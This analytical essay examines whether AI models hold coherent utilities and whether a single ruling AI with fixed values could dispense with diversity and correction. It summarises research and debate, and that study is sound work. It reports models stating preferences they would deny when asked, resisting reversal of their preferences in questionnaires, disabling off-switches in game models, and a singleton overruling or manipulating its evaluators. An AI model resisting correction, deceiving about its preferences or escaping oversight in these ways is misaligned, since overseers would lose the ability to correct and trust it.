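One result fits the coherence argument badly. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to sixty months. As models got larger, hyperbolic discounting described their answers better and constant-rate discounting described them worse. They emphasise that hyperbolic discounters give the distant future considerable weight. But if a model's choices followed the same curve as time passed, its preferences between dated rewards would reverse, as Ana's did. In this respect, the more capable models were more like people and less like ideal maximisers.

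The content of the utilities also suggests that they come from people. More capable models had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to training on much the same text. We would expect this if models pick up values from the culture around them, as Henrich thinks people do. Developers may not want all of these values. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

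Omohundro predicted that a capable agent would try to keep its utility function. Larger models assigned lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, but this shows only which futures they would choose on a questionnaire. Developers can change a model's preferences quite easily. When researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So a utility function that is stable across different wordings of a question may still change the next time the model is trained.

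### Seven steps up a ladder

In June 2026, two teams tested whether such utilities predict what models do when the questions change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of statements from the earlier study by varying a single feature of each, such as the depth of a recession. People then revised some of these seven-step ladders, and a further model checked them all, leaving 100.

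The researchers then compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements from outside it, asking each question 20 times. Suppose one of the outside statements describes a new trade agreement. A model that prefers a mild recession to a deep one should choose the mild recession over the trade agreement at least as often as it chooses the deep one. For each ladder and outside statement, the researchers plotted how often the model chose each step, which gave 3,000 curves per model. They counted the share of curves that never fell from one step to the next. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the results were:

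| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models "with reasoning" work through the question in writing before they answer. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 models of every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Larger models didn't always do better, since Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training a small model to imitate a larger one may give the small model more coherent values. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made less difference. It raised the score of Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest in the study, but lowered that of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

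The test is very strict. If a model chooses the fourth step in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in only 9, the curve fails, even if every other step goes the right way. If each of the six moves up the ladder independently had a 92% chance of avoiding a fall, only about 61% of curves (0.92^6) would pass, close to the average of 59.5% across all 16 model configurations. An agent with a stable utility function and a little noise could easily score this low. On average, the closest curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in how often models chose each step.

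The test also passes flat curves, because they never fall, so a model that ignored the ladder completely could score 100%. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, and with reasoning only 58% of them showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share in the study. Some flatness is reasonable, since an outside statement may be so attractive that no step on the ladder can beat it. But reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all three GPT-5.4 models. Part of reasoning's benefit may therefore come from making choices more one-sided, which makes small reversals less likely.

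Even so, some of the reversals look like real contradictions. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. They rated a mild recession as better than a deep one, yet sometimes chose the deep one more often against the same alternative. A preference gap between the ladder and the outside statement could account for a fall from 10 choices to 9, but a fall from 18 to 5 would be hard to explain this way. Bales's point about exploitation applies here too, because models are rarely asked to make trades involving recessions and so face little pressure to be consistent about them.

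### Preferring a prize without working for it

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving various numbers of people or animals. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

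For each task, one version of the prompt promised an outcome that the model ranked highly and another promised one that it ranked low. Three other models then judged which piece of work was better without seeing the promises. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt in the same way:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
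| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome won about half the time. It had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas telling the models to try hard had a clear effect in 25. Using outcomes further apart in the model's ranking made no more difference, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

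One might expect this result from an expected utility maximiser that was indifferent to effort, since it would do its best for either prize, provided it valued each at all. But an instruction to try hard improved the work, which shouldn't have happened if the models were already doing their best. Part of the improvement may have been stylistic, because the instruction made models write longer pieces with rarer words, and the judges tended to favour longer pieces.

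Alternatively, the models may not have believed in the sponsor. A person who thinks a prize is imaginary won't work harder for it, even if she wants it. But harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models didn't ignore the promises altogether. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that aversion could affect a model's work even if its general ranking of outcomes doesn't.

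The fitted utilities therefore predict new choices of the same kind very well, but not how hard a model will work for the things it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Both results are consistent with a model that has learned which outcomes people consider better and uses this knowledge when asked for a judgement, without necessarily wanting to bring those outcomes about. The researchers didn't test the most advanced models, and they accept that motivation could appear in settings they haven't tried.

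### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

An expected utility maximiser needs probabilities as well as utilities. If a model's output puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 30%, its treatment decision may or may not be based on that figure. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four medical settings by asking for the probability in one conversation and a decision in another.

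Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and recommends treatment for 40 of them. If the stated 30% reflects all the model's information about whether they are ill, the disease should be equally common among the treated and the untreated. If 20 of the 40 treated patients have it, but only 10 of the other 60, the model's decisions must reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. The researchers also checked whether, as the stated probability rose, the model's decisions shifted towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

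We can run these tests without knowing the model's utility function, but we must assume that its utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. This assumption rules out utility functions like the one Shah constructed for his twitching robot.

Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions revealed more than their stated probabilities did, but that the difference was small in the strongest models. This partly supports the view that capable agents are more coherent. It doesn't show that those models maximise expected utility, because many kinds of noisy or partly rational agent could also pass the tests, including the kind in the information-cost model. An agent that weights probabilities as prospect theory predicts could also pass the check on stated information.

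### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

A different way to study coherence is to look at how models fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should make similar mistakes each time, while one without a stable goal should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same task at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The two combine as

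error = bias² + variance.

The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share can rise even when a model improves in every way:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The stronger model has a quarter of the weaker model's error, and its answers vary less. Its incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

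Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and answered questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes. On all these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

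This could be because models reason longest about the hardest questions. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question into those that followed more reasoning than usual and those that followed less. The answers that followed more reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, but a model might also reason for longer on attempts where it is unsure. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So these results don't really conflict with those of Ajayi and colleagues, who found that switching reasoning on usually made choices more consistent.

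As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

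Averaging several attempts reduces the scatter. If the stronger model in the table gave six independent answers and we averaged them, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and its incoherence from 60% to 20%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

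They also report a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. The rankings may also reflect how many different things each entity does, since a person has many more opportunities than an insect to behave inconsistently.

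### What the measure leaves out

Critics object most strongly to the definition of incoherence. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous writer RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error comes from variance. He doesn't see why that classification should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals coherently. By the same definition, a rock is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with such a small bias would put us in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligent systems. Another commenter, apparently from the research team, agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

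*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion even if one accepts the definition. The measure is also a poor guide to whether an agent has a stable utility function. Someone who always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a large bias, but she is mistaken rather than pursuing a goal of her own. A chess player who desperately wants to win may lose to stronger opponents in a different way every time, so her results vary a lot even though her goal never changes. To learn about goals, we would need to vary the obstacles and see whether the agent kept working towards the same result.

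Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, on models from that year. In 2026, AI agents persistently pursued their tasks' objectives over long runs, so inconsistent answers to exam questions may be a poor guide to how current systems fail.

### Several voices in one transcript

Inconsistent behaviour could also come from parts of a model that favour different answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) offers some evidence of internal disagreement in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning. The researchers classified the perspectives expressed in this reasoning and examined features inside the models that correspond to personality traits and kinds of expertise. They found a much wider range of perspectives, and more conflict between those perspectives, than in models that hadn't learned to reason at length. The researchers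 think this internal debate, and not just the extra computation, explains why such models reason better. They compare it with human groups, which can solve problems better when their members think differently and the discussion is well organised.

These voices needn't be subagents in the sense that coalitional agency requires. A novelist with one set of goals can write an argument between an optimist and a sceptic to work out what she thinks. The researchers describe the models as simulating a society. When the voices discuss a mathematical problem, they may all be trying to find the right answer and disagree only about how to find it. A single expected utility maximiser with limited computation could benefit from arguing with itself in this way.

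The case for real subagents would be stronger if the same voice appeared in unrelated problems and kept favouring the same outcomes, or if, like the part of Ana that wanted to write, it exaggerated its claims to get its way. Researchers could also suppress the features behind one voice and see what changed. If suppressing a cautious voice made the model take risks that the other voices had argued for, the cautious voice would have been acting much like a subagent. If the model only made more arithmetic mistakes, the voice was probably just a way of checking the work.

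## Could a single ruling agent with fixed values do without diversity and feedback?

A model that debates itself may catch its own arithmetic mistakes, but it would have more trouble catching a mistake in its goals, because every side of the debate may share those goals. People rarely have this problem, since most of us live among others who want different things and tell us so. A single ruling agent, however, might be able to overrule anyone who disagreed with it.

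### One agency at the top

A singleton is a world order, not a type of mind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives as examples a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten. A moral code would also qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on others. All of these could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of rival powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations.

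So a singleton needn't have a utility function. A world republic could have cyclic preferences, like the council that had to choose between a library, a pool and a road. The worrying case is a singleton with a fixed utility function.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why a single ruling agent with fixed values might do without diversity and feedback, using much the same argument that Omohundro made about self-improving systems. He applies the argument only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, because an agent will drop a subgoal whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final goals.

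Like Omohundro, Bostrom makes exceptions for agents with goals about their own goals and for agents that need to save memory. He adds that an agent might change its goals to make others trust it, or because others care what its goals are. These last two exceptions hardly apply to a singleton, because it has no equals whose trust it needs or whose wishes it must respect. It therefore has unusually few reasons to correct its own goals, and nobody else can correct them.

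### Facts, means and ends

A machine that governed the world and wanted only to maximise the number of people alive could receive three kinds of feedback. A census might show that there are fewer people than the machine thought, which is feedback on facts. A trial might show that clinics save more lives per dollar than hospitals, which is feedback on means. Its subjects might also tell it that a smaller number of happier people would be better, which is feedback on ends.

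The ruling agent would have good reason to carry out the census and the trial. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and adds that Frank Ramsey had proved such a result in an unpublished note.

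Suppose the machine must plant a valley with either rice or wheat. Rice will feed 10 million people in a wet year and nobody in a dry one, while wheat will feed 6 million in either. Wet and dry years are equally likely, so rice feeds 5 million on average, and without a forecast the machine plants wheat. Now suppose it gets a free forecast that is right 80% of the time. When the forecast is for rain, rice feeds 8 million on average, so the machine plants rice. When the forecast is for drought, it plants wheat and feeds 6 million. The average number of people fed rises from 6 million to 7 million. If the forecast were right only 55% of the time, the machine would plant wheat whatever the forecast was, so the forecast would neither help nor hurt.

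In general, write E_k for the possible results of looking, P(E_k) for their probabilities, and EU(a | E_k) for the expected utility of act a given result E_k. Good's theorem is that

Σ P(E_k) max_a EU(a | E_k) ≥ max_a Σ P(E_k) EU(a | E_k).

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. An agent that looks first can always ignore what it sees, so it can't expect to do worse.

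The theorem also covers learning which means work best, because it is a fact that clinics save more lives than hospitals. But it holds only under certain conditions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who shouldn't look at a plot summary before choosing a crime novel, because learning who the villain is would spoil it. Looking can also backfire if rivals change their behaviour in response. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, who may include people who can't rank two careers. A singleton with a precise utility function and no rivals avoids several of these problems, so the theorem probably fits it better than it fits us.

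But the theorem concerns what the agent expects, given the possibilities it has considered. If the machine has never considered that its fertiliser might make people infertile, it won't see the value of checking.

### Why ends are different

Suppose the machine judges plans by the number of people alive, and it can support either 20 billion people in misery or 10 billion in comfort. It would choose the first plan. If it came to care about happiness, it would choose the second, so by its current standard that change in values would be worse by 10 billion lives.

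The agent may still listen to complaints, but it uses them only to increase the number of people. If miserable people have fewer children, it will learn this from them and make them less miserable.

The same holds for any fixed utility function, because an act chosen to maximise a different one can't score higher than the act that scores highest on this one. Good's theorem doesn't change this, since the same utility function appears on both sides of the inequality.

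Some philosophers reply that a machine that outdid us in every field would also outdo us in ethics, and so would see that its goal was wrong. Bostrom answers that by intelligence he means skill at prediction and at choosing means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals and still be unable to understand those facts. It could also follow a moral argument and remain unmoved, as a historian can follow the theology of a dead religion without believing it.

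### An agent that isn't sure what to want

Designers could instead build an agent that is uncertain what its utility function should be. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but doesn't know exactly what they are. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the human. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the plan will go ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. This is Good's theorem again, with the human as the free evidence. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and disappears sooner if the human sometimes gives the wrong answer:

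| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more realistic model. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off-switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

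Researchers at MIRI object that the uncertainty won't last. A capable agent can study what people want until it has little left to learn, and then it has no reason to let them overrule it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme version, in which the agent takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) has a joke about an AI that is wrongly sure that humans want the universe filled with paperclips, and is uncertain only about what colour they would like.

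If the agent can't learn any more, it must act on what uncertainty remains. Let p_i be the probability it gives to U_i being the right utility function. It will then maximise

Σ p_i U_i,

which is itself a fixed utility function. (This assumes that the candidates share a common scale.)

Supporters of the approach reply that if the right utility function is among the candidates, and the agent learns about it in the right way, we should be glad when it stops deferring. This is fair, but it requires designers to get the learning rule right the first time. Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests that this is hard, because we can't separate people's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone. A singleton with the wrong rule would treat our protests as more data to interpret by that rule.

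An agent's existing values may also lead it to manipulate how it learns new ones, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*. Learning about facts usually doesn't create this incentive. The machine that wants a large population might arrange to consult only people who want large families. Armstrong claims that this problem can be fully solved for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, but such designs may be too restrictive.

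Another objection is that there may be no right utility function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) notes that being unsure which utility function people have is different from being unsure whether they have one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If he was right, an agent that keeps refining its estimate of how we weigh one against the other will end up with a number it has invented.

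An agent can also be uncertain because its own goals are vague. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. They see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have most of what they want.

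London and Mohseni assume that the value an agent now gives an option equals the average value it expects to give that option after thinking more carefully. Suppose the baker values sharing at 5 and fighting at 4. She expects that thinking will reveal two equally likely ways of sharing, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. Once she knows what they are, she can propose the better one and get 8 instead of 5, so she should think before she acts. London and Mohseni prove that refining one's values in this way has positive expected utility under broad conditions.

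This gives even a utility maximiser a reason to reflect on what it wants. But the modelled changes make an agent's existing commitments more precise rather than replacing them. The machine could start to distinguish between ways of being alive that it had treated as the same, but the theorem gives it no reason to adopt a goal it doesn't already have in some form.

### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument that a single planner can't know enough. In a 1945 essay, he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less without having to know why. A planner would need to collect details from all of them and send back instructions before the details went out of date.

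Hayek's argument is about facts and means. It would give a single ruling agent a reason to use markets, just as a company may let its branches set their own opening hours, but it doesn't show that the branches should have different goals.

Evolution gives a more general argument for variety. One disease can kill a whole field of identical plants, but some plants in a mixed field will probably resist it. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to goals. A proxy is a measure that an agent pursues in place of what really matters, and proxy failure happens when pursuing the measure no longer serves what matters. The paper describes hunger, thirst and the urge to mate as proxies for reproductive success. These work well in balance, but in addiction a single goal dominates the others.

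To see why variety helps, suppose a school can either teach well, which raises scores on every test by 6 points, or drill its pupils for one test, which raises the score on that test by 10 and does nothing for the others. The school will drill if the ministry uses only one test. But if the ministry averages three different tests, drilling for one adds only 3.3 points to the average while good teaching adds 6, so the school will teach well.

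A singleton could use three tests too and still be a single maximiser, because an average of several measures can be a utility function. But the school may eventually find a trick that works on all three tests, and then somebody has to notice and write a fourth. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues therefore want the pool of proxies to keep changing. They also want agents to spend time apart, so that they don't all adopt the same approach. They cite an experiment in which groups solved problems better when members worked alone for a while and then compared answers.

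Their article is a short commentary that gathers examples from other people's research, and most of the examples include an outside standard for judging the proxy. Natural selection removes animals whose drives serve them badly, and the ministry can ask employers whether school leavers can read. If a singleton's final goal is the bad proxy, the singleton has no further goal to judge it by.

### When everyone belongs to one culture

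The economist Robin Hanson thinks that human societies already have too little variety. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures a few centuries ago. They often faced famine, war and disease, so cultures with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear. Most have since merged into a rich and peaceful global culture whose values change quickly, and little now removes the harmful changes. Hanson cites falling fertility as a symptom. He expects machines that inherit our values or our habits of cultural change to have the same problem.

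He also doubts that a world government could last. He says that every organism, organisation and machine so far has decayed, and that the only remedy we have seen is for newer versions to replace older ones, but a world government would have nothing to replace it.

One reader objected that people can improve their values by thinking about them. They notice conflicts between their goals and revise those goals until further thought would change nothing, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This process could make a singleton's goals consistent, but consistent goals aren't necessarily good. The machine whose only goal is more people would have no conflict to resolve.

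A stronger reply to Hanson is that natural selection favours cultures that survive and spread, whether or not the people in them live well. He admits that the old system made many people miserable. His point about decay is also weaker for software, which can compare copies of its goals and repair any that differ. That would keep the goals the same but wouldn't ensure that millions of subordinate programs kept serving them.

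Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue against imagining advanced AI as one enormous mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the whole system's role in the economy, and the system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. They expect future AI to resemble a growing city of people and machines, and cite evidence that reasoning models simulate debates. They also want AI systems with different values to check each other. For example, a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring software.

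This is a good argument against expecting a solitary genius, but Bostrom's singleton need not be one. He allows it to contain "an enormous variety of independent agents", as a liberal democracy does. The proposal for auditors with different values is more of a challenge to the idea of a singleton, because it requires that no agency be able to overrule them all.

### Three judges and three copies

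Auditors are useful only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose a court of three judges decides by majority, and each judge independently gets 10% of cases wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, so the court is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the three judges were copies of one judge and all made the same mistakes, the court would be wrong in 10% of cases.

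A court of eleven independent judges is wrong about 0.03% of the time, while a court of eleven copies is still wrong 10% of the time. Partial independence helps much less than full independence. If all eleven judges rely on the same newspaper in half of the cases, and so act as copies in those, the court will be wrong about 5% of the time, and adding more judges will hardly improve it.

Independence isn't enough to make a majority more accurate than its best member either. Suppose one judge is wrong in 10% of cases, and two independent colleagues are each wrong in 40%. The majority is then wrong in 20.8% of cases, about twice as often as the best judge alone. A singleton that was much wiser than everyone else could reasonably refuse to be outvoted on matters of fact.

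The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem in 2004 that seems to favour variety over ability. In their model, problem solvers search for the best of many solutions. Each solver starts at one solution, moves to better ones by its own method, and stops when that method finds no improvement. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

Here is a small case with four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4:

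| Starting value | Where Ivy stops | Where Joe stops | Where both together stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3 | 4 |

Ivy is better than Joe, but two copies of Ivy still get stuck at 3, while Ivy and Joe together always reach 4.

Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that some solver can improve on any solution short of the best, and that one type of solver is best on average. If we draw enough solvers and pick the top performers, we will get a team of copies of that type. A large enough team drawn at random will almost certainly include every type, so it won't get stuck before it finds the best solution.

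In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised Hong and Page's theorem as close to trivial, since its assumptions guarantee that a team with every type succeeds and a team of copies doesn't. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which random teams beat teams of the best performers, even though the best performers weren't exact copies of one another. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues found in 2019 that this result depends on how random the problem is. When nearby solutions have similar values, so that skill on one part of the problem carries over to another, teams of the best performers can do better than random teams.

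For a singleton, the most important assumption in Hong and Page's theorem is that all the solvers agree on what each solution is worth. The theorem is about different ways of searching for the same thing, so a single ruler could employ both Ivy and Joe.

### Exploring from the inside

In Beren Millidge's account, values originate as strategies for cooperation among rough equals. In July 2026 he asked whether a single ruling agent could produce the benefits of variety within itself, and he leans towards thinking it could.

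Faster communication and cheaper computation should reduce the amount of knowledge that stays local. Large internet companies already plan centrally across huge areas of activity. Distance would still delay messages in a singleton spread over many planets. Evolution's mutations are close to random, and a central system can generate random variations as well as nature can. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in a league of competing versions of itself. DeepMind designed the league and gave it a single overall objective.

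A singleton could also waste less effort. Suppose ten inventors each independently choose one of ten research paths at random. On average, they try only 10 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 6.5 different paths. A coordinator could cover all ten by assigning one inventor to each.

But suppose the coordinator is sure that one path is a dead end and sends nobody there. If that path leads to the only discovery worth making, the coordinator will never find it, while the ten independent inventors have a 65% chance of finding it. Their duplication protects them against a mistake they don't know they might make.

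Millidge thinks random variation is easy to create, and that the hard part is reproducing what an entrepreneur does in spending years on an idea that everyone else thinks is bad. Most such ideas are bad, but a few matter enormously. Companies struggle to support these projects internally, partly because a successful one may destroy their existing business. Millidge thinks that solving AI alignment would remove much of this conflict of interest. The singleton would still have to keep funding work that it judged to be bad.

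The singleton would therefore need evaluators that disagree with it, and with each other, about which paths are promising. Millidge would extend this to values, so that the singleton also explored different views of what counts as success. If the evaluators are too weak, the singleton will only explore in ways it already approves of, but if they are strong enough to act on their disagreement, it may split apart. He wonders whether a system with all these features would have become decentralised again.

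Disagreement about means seems manageable for a single ruling agent. A central bank can pay a team to attack its own forecasts, because both want the forecasts to be right. Disagreement about ends is harder. Suppose a machine whose goal is to increase the population creates an evaluator that cares about happiness. By the machine's standard, the evaluator's advice is useful when it finds a better way to increase the population, and harmful whenever it makes the population smaller. Bostrom writes that a singleton might increase its internal diversity if this helped it achieve its goals. A singleton with fixed goals has no other reason to do so. It could tolerate philosophers who disagreed with its ends, but it would have no reason to give them a veto.

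### What plurality costs

None of this shows that a world without a singleton would be better. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known account of how competition can destroy what the competitors value. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would make $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. If nobody filters the waste, they all make nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, each makes $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he makes $999 and the others make $699. The others have the same incentive to switch theirs off, and if they all do, they make nothing again, although none of them wanted a polluted lake.

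Alexander thinks the same process wears away anything that doesn't help its owner compete, including art, leisure and kindness. He concludes that only something powerful enough to end the competition could protect human values in the long run, and he hopes for a superintelligence that shares them. Hanson agrees that competition shapes what survives, but he thinks we can't do without it and wants values to face more selection. Bostrom partly agrees with Alexander, since he sees no firm reason for evolution to push in good directions. He adds that rival powers might use up the resources of space in a race to colonise it.

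He also recognises the opposite danger. If a singleton goes bad, he writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." If one state among many ruins itself, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants, or show its people a better way to live.

Whether one world government is safer than many depends on how much harm one bad state can do to the rest. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of turning disastrous over the next century. With a single world government, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under a disastrous one. With ten independent governments, the chance that all ten turn disastrous is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If any disastrous government could kill everybody, ten governments would be far more dangerous than one.

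Some arrangements fall between these extremes. The fish farmers could appoint an inspector who fines anyone without a filter but otherwise leaves the farmers alone. Bostrom imagines a singleton of this kind, which enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost invisible. Its subjects could pursue very different ends and learn from each other's failures. But someone must choose the conditions, and if the singleton's values are fixed, nobody will be able to change those conditions later.

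A world of many AI systems would not correct itself automatically either. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prefer many limited agents to one powerful system because a single system is a central point of failure. They acknowledge that such agents could collude or capture their regulators, and warn that an orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful system.

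### What would count as evidence

Hyland and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that groups of AI agents do better than single agents on tasks that they can split up, explore or argue over, while single agents may do better on tasks that require one long chain of reasoning. This evidence concerns the means of achieving a goal, and it would favour Hayek over Millidge only if groups kept their advantage even when the single agent could create as many helpers as it liked.

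A more direct test would measure how independent one system can make its own judges. Researchers could give eleven copies of one model different instructions and information, have them vote on questions with known answers, and then repeat the test with eleven models that different companies had trained on different data. If the copies' majority were wrong about as rarely as the other group's, a singleton could probably supply its own variety. If the copies kept making the same mistakes under every set of instructions, a singleton would need judges from outside.

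To test feedback on ends, researchers could plant a mistake in the goal. Suppose they tell a group of agents to run a simulated hospital with the shortest possible waiting times, although the researchers want healthy patients. The agents can cut waiting times by turning sick people away. In one version, a central agent appoints all the evaluators and can dismiss them. In another, evaluators with different goals can block the central agent's decisions. The result would support Millidge's view if the central agent set up evaluators that objected to the planted goal, let them overrule it, and still held the system together. If it dismissed them as soon as they lengthened the waiting times, that would support the argument that a fixed utility function gives no reason to revise ends. The result would favour plurality only if the blocking evaluators did more than bring the hospital to a halt.

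If Hanson is right, cultures that mix less with the global one should keep norms that help them last, and those norms should vary more from place to place. If isolated cultures had the same troubles as everyone else once they became rich, wealth would explain those troubles better than monoculture.

Outside an experiment, nobody has known right answers against which to check a society's ends. A society that abandons slavery or starts to care about animals will usually approve of the change afterwards, but so would a society that had changed for the worse, since each judges by its current values. It would be better evidence of improvement if groups that started with different values, and had little contact, repeatedly moved towards the same values after hearing the same facts and arguments. That would suggest that disagreement can improve ends, and that a singleton with fixed values would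 miss those improvements. If the groups' values didn't converge, the case for keeping many groups would rest on the risk of letting any one of them rule.
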